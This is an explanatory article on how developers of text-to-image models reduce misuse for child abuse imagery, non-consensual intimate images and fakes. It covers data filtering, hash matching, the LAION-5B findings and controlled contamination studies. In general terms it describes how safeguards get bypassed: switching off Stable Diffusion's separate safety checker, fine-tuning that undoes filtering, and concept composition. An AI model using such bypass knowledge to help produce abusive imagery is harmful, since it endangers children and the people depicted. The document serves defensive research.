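# How harm mitigation is designed into generative models and their training

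## Image generators, their misuse, and where a developer can intervene

Harm mitigation in generative AI means reducing the damage that people can do with models that produce images, video, text or other content. Some measures apply once a model is finished, such as a service refusing a request or a website taking down a picture. Others are part of developing the model, from choosing the training examples to deciding whether to publish the result. Measures taken during development matter most for dual-use models, whose ordinary abilities serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A model that can draw convincing people for an advertising agency can also draw them for a blackmailer, and it has no separate part for blackmail that the developer could leave out.

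Image generators are the clearest example of the problem. The most common kind is the text-to-image model, which turns a written description (the prompt) and random noise into an image.

### How a text-to-image model works

A developer trains an image generator on captioned images, often billions of them, collected mostly from the web. The model learns from the captions which words go with which shapes, textures and scenes. The model has three components. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer the image. A large network called the generative backbone forms the image. An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and expands a latent back into pixels.

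*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this arrangement, which the Stable Diffusion models use. Their backbone is a diffusion model, a network that forms an image by removing noise step by step. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest often took hundreds of GPU days. Rombach and colleagues instead ran the diffusion model on the latent, where the autoencoder has already discarded detail that the eye hardly notices.

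In each of a very large number of training steps, the code compresses an image and adds random noise ε of a random strength t. The backbone estimates the noise as ε̂ from the noisy latent z, the strength t and the encoded caption c. The code then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c)‖². The caption enters through cross-attention, which lets each region of the forming image draw on the most relevant parts of the caption. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise, uses the backbone to remove a little of it at each of many steps, and passes the cleaned latent to the autoencoder. The error term measures only how accurately the backbone estimates the noise, so training improves accuracy on whatever the images depict, whether or not the subject is welcome.

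According to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), developers usually train only the backbone and reuse an existing text encoder and autoencoder, because training all three is expensive. A developer who cleans the backbone's training data therefore still uses two components that other people trained on other data.

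The early proposals for building safeguards into image generators were designed for generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator alongside a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the generator's pictures from real ones, and the generator improves by learning to fool it. Once trained, the generator is fast because it produces an image in a single pass, while a diffusion model needs many steps. Rombach and colleagues note that GANs are also hard to train and tend to miss some of the variety in their data. GANs achieved their best results mostly on collections of limited variety. A GAN might produce only faces, so its developer could reason about everything it could generate, whereas a text-to-image diffusion model takes open-ended requests on almost any subject. Developers therefore need new evidence that a safeguard suited to a face generator works on such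 a broad model before they rely on it there.

The model a developer publishes is often only a starting point, because users can fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset. They often do this through LoRAs, which are small sets of added weights. Training updates only the added weights and leaves the original ones frozen, and the user later combines the two (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026, *From Celebrities to Anyone*). Personalization is fine-tuning on a few pictures so that the model can depict a particular person or object. A family can use it to put their dog into a storybook, but it works equally well on photographs of a classmate.

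### The main misuses and their scale

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) here means sexual images of a real person made without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of anyone under 18, and many countries' laws already cover photorealistic AI-generated versions that reproduce a real child's likeness. Deceptive fakes present an invented scene as a record of a real event. *Monet* (2026), a survey of open text-to-image models tailored for harmful services, adds hateful content and intellectual property infringement to these categories.

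These misuses give a developer different targets. CSAM is unacceptable whatever its maker intends, so a developer can try to remove the model's ability to produce it altogether. Whether an image is NCII depends on who appears in it and whether that person agreed, and neither fact is visible in the pixels. A deceptive fake may use an innocuous picture. The same image of a flooded street can appear in a film's storyboard or a false news report, and the two uses differ only in how someone presents the image.

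The best recent counts concern child abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that looks for and assesses such material, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (*IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*, 2026). *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), from the news service bdnews24.com, puts the numbers at 6,310 and roughly 4,500. These counts cover only images that analysts found and judged to meet the legal definition. The amount in circulation is unknown, and part of any increase may reflect better searching. The images harm real children. Offenders generate new images of past victims and turn innocent photographs of other children into sexual ones. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, from the child-protection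 nonprofit Thorn, explains that photorealistic fakes also slow the search for children who are being abused now.

In a study of fakes of adults, Cui and colleagues tracked one board of the anonymous forum 4chan for 41 days in early 2026 and found 24,105 sexual images and videos that they classed as AI fakes of real people. Of these, 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of the difference arises because the best-known site in the earlier work accepted only celebrity targets, while the forum has no such rule. The classifier that separated celebrities from others was also only 88% accurate on a small test set. Even with a generous allowance for error, private individuals make up a large share of the people that forum users target.

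### Direct misuse, adaptation, and who holds the weights

Creţu and colleagues separate two routes to a harmful image. In direct misuse, a person prompts the model as it is. In misuse after adaptation, the person first changes the model's weights, by fine-tuning or personalization, and then prompts the altered model. Which route is open depends largely on how the developer released the model. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through a service that can check requests and outputs, though some hosted services also sell fine-tuning to their customers. An open-weight model can be downloaded, run and changed by anyone. Misuse of this second kind no longer takes much skill, because other people share altered models and build simple apps on them, so the person who types the request may never touch the weights.

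Hosting a model lets its developer apply checks, but this only reduces misuse if the developer applies them. After Elon Musk's company xAI added a one-click image-editing feature to Grok, its hosted AI tool, Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) extrapolated these figures from a sample. "Sexualized" is a wider category than NCII, but users could produce all of these images without access to Grok's weights.

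The IWF's head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, has called on companies to build tools "which cannot be abused this way". Creţu and colleagues point out that no one can strictly establish that a model is safe against either route, because theory is too weak to prove it and no test can cover every possible prompt and starting noise. They propose instead to measure how difficult the abuse is, using a game borrowed from cryptography. An attacker, who may first adapt the model, draws a prompt and generates an image, and wins if the image has the properties the attacker wanted. If a single attempt wins with probability r, then at least one of n independent attempts wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Q is the smallest number of attempts that brings this probability to a chosen level, such as 95%. At that level, Q is 29 when one attempt in ten succeeds and 299 when one in a hundred does.

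The attacker's total time is then t₁ + t₂Q, where t₁ is the time to adapt the model and t₂ the time to generate and inspect one image. A defense holds against that attacker if the total exceeds a limit that the developer sets in advance; the paper suggests something like 20 years. For a hosted model, the developer aims to make Q very large. For an open-weight model, the developer aims to raise t₁ until adapting the model takes about as long as training one from scratch, because an attacker spends t₁ only once and then works with whatever Q the altered model has. Existing adaptation methods take less than an hour. The paper acknowledges that the measure describes one attacker with one strategy, and that a better strategy may exist that no tester has tried.

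### Composition

Keeping every example of an image out of the training data may not prevent a model from generating it, because models can combine concepts they never saw together in training. This ability is called composition. The sample prompt in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* asks for an astronaut in a jungle. Photographs of such a scene must be very rare, but photographs of astronauts and of jungles are plentiful, and a model that has learned both can put one inside the other. Most of the value of these models lies in this ability, since a user who wanted only existing scenes could search for a photograph.

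Removing CSAM from the training data is necessary to protect children but not enough, because a model that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult sexual content may combine the two. Creţu and colleagues conclude that a developer must remove at least one of the two kinds of content, and child-safety organizations recommend keeping images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Some users objected when Stability AI cut sexual images from its second generation of models. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports that Emad Mostaque, then head of the company, responded that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model with both kinds of content. Because testing whether a model can sexualize children would be illegal and unethical, Creţu and colleagues study a harmless combination, a child wearing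 glasses, and treat "child" as the concept that the developer has tried to remove.

### The filter beside the model

Stable Diffusion 1.x relied on safeguards applied after the model was trained. The CompVis research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich developed the underlying method, and Stability AI supplied computing power and released the model with open weights in August 2022. The training images came from LAION-5B, a loosely curated web collection in which researchers later found CSAM. The model came with a license that, in the words of Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, treated ethical and legal use "as your responsibility". It also came with a safety classifier, "included by default in the overall software package", which checked finished images and withheld those it classified as unsuitable. According to the announcement, users could readily adjust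 the classifier's parameters.

In the published files of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the safety checker has its own folder, separate from those of the text encoder, the backbone and the autoencoder. The backbone runs before the checker and does not depend on it, so without the checker the model generates the same images and none are blocked. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, judge that anyone who downloaded the system could trivially switch off the filter, and that license terms are in effect unenforceable once the weights are public. Within months, communities had formed around making NCII with altered versions, and in 2026 the Stable Diffusion family still accounted for about 42% of the images in the forum study by Cui and colleagues.

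OpenAI had released a comparable model, DALL-E 2, four months earlier. It kept the model behind its own service, filtered sexual images out of the training data, screened both prompts and outputs, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual content out of the model, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII of chosen individuals at scale. The comparison supports the view that a developer's choices affect misuse, but it cannot show which choice made the difference, because the two releases differed in training data, access and monitoring. Openness also has benefits. Stability AI argues in *Stable Safety* that open models let researchers and authorities examine how a model operates.

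### Where a developer can act

A developer can first intervene in the training data. Data filtering means removing chosen kinds of example before training, so that the model never learns from them directly. A mistake found later may mean repeating the training, which is expensive. The next opportunity is the architecture, the arrangement of the model's components. A developer can try to place a safeguard where removing it would also damage the model's ability to generate images, unlike in Stable Diffusion 1.x.

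After the main training run, a developer can still use concept erasure, which alters the model so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept. This takes far fewer resources than retraining from scratch. For open-weight models, its value depends on tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard in the weights survives later fine-tuning. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a paper on the harms of such imagery, counts careful choice of training data among the safeguards that are harder to get around, but warns that adversarial fine-tuning can still undo it.

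Developers can also mark a model's output, which leaves the model's abilities unchanged. A watermark is a hidden signal in an output that a detector can read to tell which model or user produced it. It can expose a fake or help trace an offender, but it does little for a person whose classmates have already seen a fake picture of them, even if everyone knows it is fake.

Before release, the developer can test what the model will produce, both as it is and after the kind of fine-tuning users will do. Stability AI tested a beta version of Stable Diffusion with users, but Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that the company had tested the model for NCII risks. The developer's last decision is whether to host the model or publish its weights, to whom, and with which safeguards. A company can quickly correct a hosted model, but it cannot recall published weights that people have already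 copied.

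## How harmful material is filtered from training data

Several hundred million images are too many to check by hand, so developers who filter training data use classifiers, smaller models that score each image for a category such as graphic violence. The developer chooses a threshold and removes every image that scores above it. The main difficulties are building a classifier that misses few harmful images and dealing with the harmless ones it removes by mistake. In 2022, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how it handled both problems for DALL-E 2.

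### The DALL-E 2 pipeline

OpenAI wanted to filter images with graphic violence or sexual content out of hundreds of millions of captioned images. Its staff first specified what belonged in each category, then gathered a few hundred examples that did and did not fit, and trained a first classifier on them. Because a few hundred examples cannot cover everything on the web, the team then used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose the images that people label next, favoring those most likely to improve it.

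OpenAI used one form of active learning to reduce false positives, which are harmless images that a classifier flags as harmful. The team set the threshold low enough for the classifier to catch nearly all the harmful images it could recognize, along with many harmless ones, and people labelled the flagged images. Most were harmless, so training on the new labels taught the classifier not to flag similar images. The labellers also saw fewer disturbing images than they would have if searching for harmful examples.

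This method cannot find harmful images that the classifier overlooks, because nobody labels the images it does not flag. To find them, the team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different portion of the labelled data, and noted which harmful images the versions tended to miss when those images were left out of training. The team then searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking images, which people labelled. With enough computing power, each round took minutes.

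For the final pass over the whole dataset, OpenAI favored recall over precision. Recall is the share of harmful images that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful. The company reasoned that it could always teach a model more later by fine-tuning it, but that removing something a model had already learned would be much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

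To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, the text-to-image model that preceded DALL-E 2, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The version trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it, though OpenAI gave no figure for the reduction.

### The effect on representation, and reweighting

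In the same comparison, the unfiltered model drew more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", and the filtered model drew men almost exclusively. OpenAI suspected that images of women on the web may more often be sexualized, so that even an accurate filter removes more of them, and that the classifiers may themselves have been biased. As a quick measure of the effect, OpenAI checked the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%.

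OpenAI corrected the imbalance that filtering caused by giving some of the remaining images more weight during training. It explains the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Out of 100 photographs of each animal, 50 cats and 25 dogs remain, and a model trained on them will probably draw cats about twice as often. Multiplying the error on every dog picture by 2 during training has the same effect as showing each one twice, which restores the balance.

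Real filters affect many overlapping groups that nobody has listed in advance, so OpenAI computed the weights automatically. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained another classifier to estimate which dataset each image came from. The weight of an image is then

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

Because the two samples are the same size, this ratio estimates how much more common that kind of image was before filtering than after. If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered set, the probability for the filtered set is 0.2, and the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the animal example, dogs fell from 1/2 of the data to 1/3, so each dog gets a weight of 3/2, while cats rose from 1/2 to 2/3, so each cat gets a weight of 3/4. A dog therefore counts twice as much as a cat, as before.

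OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak, using a linear layer on top of a small version of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. A classifier powerful enough to reproduce the original filter would identify the removed images perfectly but give all the remaining images the same weight, so the imbalance would remain. A weaker one detects broad categories of images that the filter has made less common.

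After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within 1% of their original values, and most of the other keywords OpenAI checked also moved closer to theirs. Word counts are only a rough proxy for what a model draws. The method also aims only to restore the proportions of the original data, which already favored male chief executives. Because it can only increase the weight of images that survived the filter, it cannot restore a kind of picture that the filter removed entirely.

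### Removing duplicates

A model can also do harm by reproducing images memorized from its training data, which may expose somebody's private photograph or infringe a copyright. OpenAI's earlier internal models sometimes did this. When the company generated images for 50,000 prompts from the training data and compared each with the training image for that prompt, it found a few hundred true copies, a rate below 1%. Nearly all were simple graphics, and all had near-duplicates in the dataset. One clock face, for example, appeared many times with the hands at different hours.

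OpenAI sorted the images into clusters of similar pictures and looked for duplicates only within each cluster, because comparing every image with every other would have required checking hundreds of quadrillions of pairs. In a test on part of the data, searching within 1,024 clusters found 85% of the duplicate pairs. It missed the pairs whose two images fell in different clusters. The cluster boundaries change when the clustering starts from a different random sample, so the team ran the clustering five times, and together the runs found 97% of the pairs.

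Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, far more than the filters for sex and violence. The team worried that this would weaken the model, since near-duplicates can differ in useful ways, such as the time shown on a clock. But human judges slightly preferred the images from a model trained on the smaller dataset. That model reproduced none of its training images in the same 50,000-prompt test, even when the team compared each output with the whole dataset. A true rate of up to about 6 in 100,000 could still produce no copies in 50,000 attempts, so the test does not rule out memorization, but it shows a large improvement with no apparent loss of quality.

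### Choosing what to remove

OpenAI had filtered the training data for an earlier release much more broadly. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) judged in *GLIDE* that their full 3.5-billion-parameter model would let unskilled people make convincing fakes, so they published a 300-million-parameter model instead. They trained it on data from which they had tried to remove every image of a person, as well as violent objects and some hate symbols. According to OpenAI's model card, this filtering reduced several hundred million image-text pairs to about 67 million.

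Nichol and colleagues tested the small model with prompts meant to defeat the filtering and never obtained a recognizable image of a human. This is strong evidence about direct misuse, but not about misuse after fine-tuning. The model could also still fill in erased parts of existing pictures, and the team left misuse of that ability for further study. When they connected the model to a public CLIP network trained on unfiltered data, the pair produced some recognizable facial expressions and hateful imagery, which showed that a component trained on other data can restore some of what a filter has removed. The same network produced images of about the same quality when paired with an older public model, so the release added little to what people could already do.

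Removing images of people from the training data makes a model much less general. OpenAI reported that its filtered model knew less about the world, especially about anything involving people. It was also worse at combining several objects than models of similar size trained on the company's internal data, so its size does not explain the whole loss. OpenAI could not measure the loss properly because the usual tests contain many prompts that call for people. A model filtered this way is of little use to an advertising agency or a children's book illustrator.

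A narrower option is to keep images of people but remove adult sexual content, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The model can still draw crowds, families and portraits, but users lose nudity in art and medical illustration. The classifier also removes some harmless images by mistake, and the DALL-E 2 figures suggest these will more often show women. The filter doesn't prevent deceptive fakes of clothed people. It also doesn't affect people who keep using older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was still the most popular model for explicit images in late 2023.

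Developers can remove known child sexual abuse material from training data with almost no loss to the model's general abilities. Child-protection organizations keep databases of hashes, which are short codes computed from images that investigators have already identified. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches a slightly altered picture. The developer computes the hash of each training image and removes the matches, so no employee has to look at them. This method cannot find abuse images that no investigator has seen, and it does not prevent a model from generating new ones by combining what it learned from separate images of children and of adult sexual content.

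Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with All Tech Is Human, recommends that developers of image, video and audio models avoid data sources known to contain child sexual abuse material, and detect, remove and report any that remains in their training data. For open models, it also recommends keeping depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in that data. For models that make people in a picture look younger, it recommends excluding all adult sexual content.

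Separating depictions of children from sexual content in training data lets a developer choose which of the two a model can generate. A model for film studios or schoolbooks can keep children and exclude sexual content, and a model for adult art can do the reverse, but no model is supposed to have both. Separation requires the developer to identify children, and classifiers estimate age less reliably than they detect nudity. Thorn acknowledges that too much filtering may weaken a model in unrelated areas, and that detectors may be better at finding abuse of light-skinned children than of dark-skinned children. Filtering can also cause lasting trauma to the people who review the material.

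### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Filtering of this kind fell short in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the first Stable Diffusion models. It lists more than 5.8 billion captioned images from the web. LAION (2023), the nonprofit that compiled it, stressed that the dataset contains only links, not images, and that it had applied its own filters before publication. Companies used the dataset even though LAION's researchers had advised against using it in its original form for anything but academic research.

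The investigation began in September 2023, when another researcher alerted David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services, to suspicious keywords in the image descriptions of a public dataset (Fortune, 2023). In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined perceptual and cryptographic hash matching with classifiers and a search for images similar to those already found. The classifiers and similarity search could find candidates that were in no database.

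Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view the images. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where it could. Some of the material came from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, so avoiding obscure sites would not have kept all of it out.

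404 Media reported that a study found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in a LAION training dataset, 1,008 of which outside parties had validated. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the team had checked about 32 million entries, well under 1% of the dataset, and that it called the validated number "a significant undercount". LAION withdrew the dataset at once but could not recall the copies people had already made. The images also remained on thousands of separate websites, so no single host could delete them all.

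### How LAION cleaned the dataset

In August 2024 LAION published a revised version of the dataset, Re-LAION-5B. It had received 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian center, and more from Thiel (LAION, 2024). LAION had computed hashes of the dataset's images in early 2023 to guard against someone swapping in false pictures, so it could compare the two sets of hashes without opening a link or looking at an image. It found 2,236 links this way, including Stanford's 1,008, and removed them all. It also removed links, reported by Human Rights Watch, to images that might reveal private information about children.

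LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead, and says its result refutes estimates of many thousands. That bound covers only material that the partner organizations knew about in July 2024. LAION compared cryptographic hashes, which miss resized or re-saved copies, and hash lists don't include images that nobody has reported. The result also depended heavily on which list LAION used. The Canadian center's 14 million hashes matched 1,129 entries, while the Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million matched 18, so a developer who checked only the smaller list would have concluded that the dataset was almost clean.

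To catch material that was not on any list, LAION also used a classifier that scores how likely an image is to be unsafe. Most of the known abuse images scored above 0.99. The standard research version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million images that score above 0.95 and have suspicious keywords in their captions. Thiel had supplied hashes for 92 samples that scored below 0.95, so the classifier would have missed them at that threshold. LAION concluded that filters alone cannot protect a dataset of this size, and that anyone who compiles one should also obtain hash lists from expert organizations.

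A stricter version, research-safe, drops everything that scores above 0.45, which removes most adult content. It leaves out 176 million images, about 3% of the original. The standard version keeps roughly 111 million of these images, including much adult content, alongside ordinary pictures of children, and a model trained on it could combine the two. LAION offers both versions only to people who state their affiliation and accept conditions. Those who still have the old dataset can clean it by deleting every entry missing from the new one. The few illegal links are mixed in with millions of harmless deletions, so the list of deletions does not help people find abuse material.

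None of this changes a model already trained on the old data. The Stanford report recommended that developers withdraw generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. By early September 2024, the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

### What developers report doing

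*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects accounts of the year to April 2025 from the eleven companies that have committed to principles drawn up by Thorn and All Tech Is Human. Thorn did not audit these accounts. Google reported using hash matching and child-safety classifiers at several stages, and said that in 2025 it found "a number of instances" of CSAM in datasets before training and reported them to NCMEC. Meta said that it filters all its research data except datasets that people have fully reviewed or that come from platforms with their own screening. Anthropic, which released no image generators in that period, was still setting up hash matching. OpenAI, which had given more detail in 2022, provided one sentence saying that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content.

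The film-effects company Metaphysic gave the clearest description of how to separate depictions of children from sexual content in training data. It uses only footage from film studios, requires the consent of the people shown and has moderators review every item. Its own classifiers then separate sexual content from depictions of children. Metaphysic said that its sexual-content detector was around 95% accurate and that its age-estimation tools were less accurate. Few developers of general models could copy the whole process, since it depends on a small supply of licensed material.

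Mistral AI, which gets its image generation from Black Forest Labs, said that it removes all nudity from its image data. It reported auditing 100% of its datasets for CSAM, but Portnoff and Simpson note that this figure refers to its filtering of adult content. A classifier built for commercial pornography can miss abuse images that are low quality or contain no nudity, so Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) recommends specialized detection tools and expert review. It also says that more companies need a way to deal with composition.

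*Our Approach to Child Safety*, from the video-generator company Runway, describes a policy of training on no sexual content, whether of minors or adults, enforced with hash matching, classifiers and a language model as moderator. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* describes adult-content classifiers and checks against two CSAM hash lists. The checks found no matches, but they covered only a subset of the company's current training data.

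NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports of CSAM in 2025. MediaPost, citing Bloomberg, reported that most came from Amazon, which had scanned data intended for training its models. The other companies together made only "a handful" of reports but gave more detail about where the material came from. Amazon's sources are unlikely to have been so much worse than everyone else's. The gap more likely reflects how much each company scans, which tools it uses, and what it counts as a match. A developer's report that it found nothing therefore doesn't establish that its data is clean, because it may have searched very little of it.

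Companies face growing outside pressure to keep better records, but voluntary disclosure has declined. Thorn reports that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies are asked to document how they remove CSAM from training data, and that a working group at the standards body IEEE voted in September 2025 to send a draft child-safety standard to ballot. In December 2025, Thorn (2025) published a protocol with the UK AI Security Institute that covers a model's development from training onward. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) found that leading developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects on which they disclosed least.

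## What filtering achieves in image models

To measure what filtering achieves, a researcher has to train the same model several times and change only the training data. A record of what a developer removed doesn't show how the finished model behaves, and existing models differ in architecture, size and training as well as in data. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open-weight text-to-image models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Weaker filtering could explain that trend, but so could the greater realism of newer models. Friedrich and colleagues also ran controlled experiments of this kind for a broad range of unsafe content, and Creţu and colleagues ran them for images of children.

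### One model at several levels of contamination

Friedrich and colleagues define the contamination rate of a dataset as the share of its images that a chosen classifier labels unsafe. For N images, with A(x) equal to 1 when the classifier labels image x unsafe and 0 otherwise, the rate is

p = (1/N) Σ A(xᵢ),

and the number of unsafe images is U = Np. The unsafe-output rate, q, is the probability that a classifier flags a generated image when the prompt comes at random from a fixed test set. A classifier used this way on finished images is called a judge. "Unsafe" therefore means only what the classifiers flag.

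The team collected 7.94 million captioned images that other generators, mainly FLUX and Midjourney, had produced. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to apply a written safety policy to images, labelled about 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, unsafe. Its nine categories include nudity, violence, weapons, self-harm and disasters. The team removed all the unsafe images to make a clean dataset, and added copies of them to make datasets in which 5% and 9.6% of the images were unsafe. It also made smaller datasets of 1 million and 100,000 images. It then trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on each dataset and gave every model the same 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 were adversarial prompts meant to elicit unsafe content and 1,000 were harmless.

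Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and supplied some of the computing power. The company has an interest in how people judge filtering, but the team has made its models, images and labels available to other researchers, who can check the results.

| Training images | Contamination rate | Unsafe training images, with copies | Unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs after fine-tuning on safe images |
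|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 30.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,210 | 23.5% | 33.1% |

Among the large datasets, the unsafe-output rate rises with contamination and then levels off. The team summarized the pattern with a curve that pharmacologists use for the effect of a drug dose:

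q(p) = q₀ + Δ · pⁿ / (kⁿ + pⁿ).

Here q₀ is the rate of unsafe output without contamination, Δ is the largest rise that contamination can cause, k is the contamination rate that causes half of that rise, and n sets the steepness. The best fit has q₀ = 16.6%, Δ = 10.6 points, k = 1.2% and n = 1.16. The curve therefore levels off at about 27%, and the contamination already present in the original collection produces half of the possible rise. The curve describes the data, but a fit of four parameters to seven models doesn't prove a law. Cutting contamination from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by less than a point, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowered unsafe output by four points. A filter that misses a sizable share of the unsafe images may therefore lose much of the benefit.

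With 1.2% contamination in the training data, 20.6% of the model's output is unsafe, compared with 16.6% for the model trained on clean data. Contamination therefore accounts for about four of the 20.6 percentage points. The paper describes the rise from 1.2% to 20.6% as a 17-fold amplification, which is misleading because it ignores the clean model's rate and nine-tenths of the prompts ask for unsafe content.

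Chance also affects the results. The team trained the 0% and 1.2% models five times each from different random starting points, and generated five sets of images from each. The averages were 17.7% and 21.8%, so the gap of four points remained. But individual results for the clean data ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, so differences of a point or two between single runs deserve little weight.

### The share of unsafe images matters more than the number

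In a dataset of fixed size, raising the share of unsafe images also raises their number, so Friedrich and colleagues used the smaller datasets to separate the two. The 1-million-image dataset with 1.2% contamination has the same share of unsafe images as the full collection but an eighth as many, and the two models' unsafe-output rates, 21.5% and 20.6%, did not differ significantly. When the team put all 96,000 unsafe images from the full collection into a dataset of 1 million, making their share eight times as large, the rate rose to 26.2%.

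The rule did not hold at 100,000 images, where the rate was significantly higher at the same level of contamination. The team suspects that a dataset this small has too little variety to train the model well.

Every model trained for the same number of steps and processed 25.6 million images, counting repeats. Each image was therefore used about 26 times in a training set of 1 million and about three times in a set of 8 million. This repetition could have caused the rise to 26.2%. To check, the team trained another model at 0.6% contamination for twice as long. It processed twice as many unsafe images, but its unsafe-output rate was only 18.8%, compared with 18.4% at the original length. Doubling the contamination rate at the original length added 1.6 points. This check rests on one run, but it suggests that the share of unsafe images in the training set matters more than the total number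 processed.

If the finding holds at larger scale, a developer who doubles the size of a dataset and applies the same filter should face about the same risk, even though twice as many unsafe images get past the filter. The study's largest dataset had fewer than 9 million images, while commercial developers often use billions.

### Which requests and subjects filtering affects

For the 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe at every level of contamination, with no significant differences between levels. For the adversarial prompts, the rate rose from 18.3% with clean data to 22.8%, 28.2% and 29.2% as contamination increased. Most users would therefore never notice whether a developer had filtered the data, and a developer who tested only ordinary requests would not see the effect of filtering.

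Friedrich and colleagues say that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from adversarial prompts. That figure compares the clean dataset with one in which the team had copied unsafe images until they made up 5% of the total. Compared with the original dataset, filtering lowered that risk from 22.8% to 18.3%, a reduction of one-fifth.

The effect differed greatly by subject. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, but raising contamination from 0% to 9.6% increased weapon images in the output by only 0.8 points. Nudity rose by 2.4 points and violence by 2.1. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent relationship with contamination. The team reasons that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, while a humiliating scene can consist of ordinary people and objects whose meaning depends on context.

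Filtering reduces sexual images more than the overall figures indicate. Nudity and sexual content together made up 7.7% of all outputs at the original contamination rate and 5.1% after filtering, a reduction of about one-third. This reduction would matter most to a developer worried about non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), although the figures cover images of invented people as well as real ones.

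Filtering made little difference to measured image quality. The team used Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with a set of real photographs. A lower score means the two sets are more alike. The model trained on filtered data scored 28.1, and the one trained on the original collection scored 27.9. Automatic measures of how well images matched their prompts, and of how much people would like them, were also nearly the same. This is unsurprising, since the filter removed only 1.2% of the images. The test captions also described everyday scenes, so these scores would barely reflect any loss of quality in medical illustrations or figure drawings.

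### The unsafe images that remain after filtering

The model trained on clean data still produced unsafe images for 16.6% of the prompts. LlavaGuard might have missed some unsafe training images, but a majority of three other classifiers objected to only 1.0% of the images in the clean dataset. Keeping only the images that all four classifiers considered safe removed another 14.7% of the data, yet the unsafe-output rate fell only to 13.6%. Single training runs on clean data can differ by about as much as this drop, so even this gain is uncertain.

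The training images might also have been the problem, since other AI models had generated them. When the team trained a model on 1.5 million real web images, filtered the same way, the rate rose to 23.1%.

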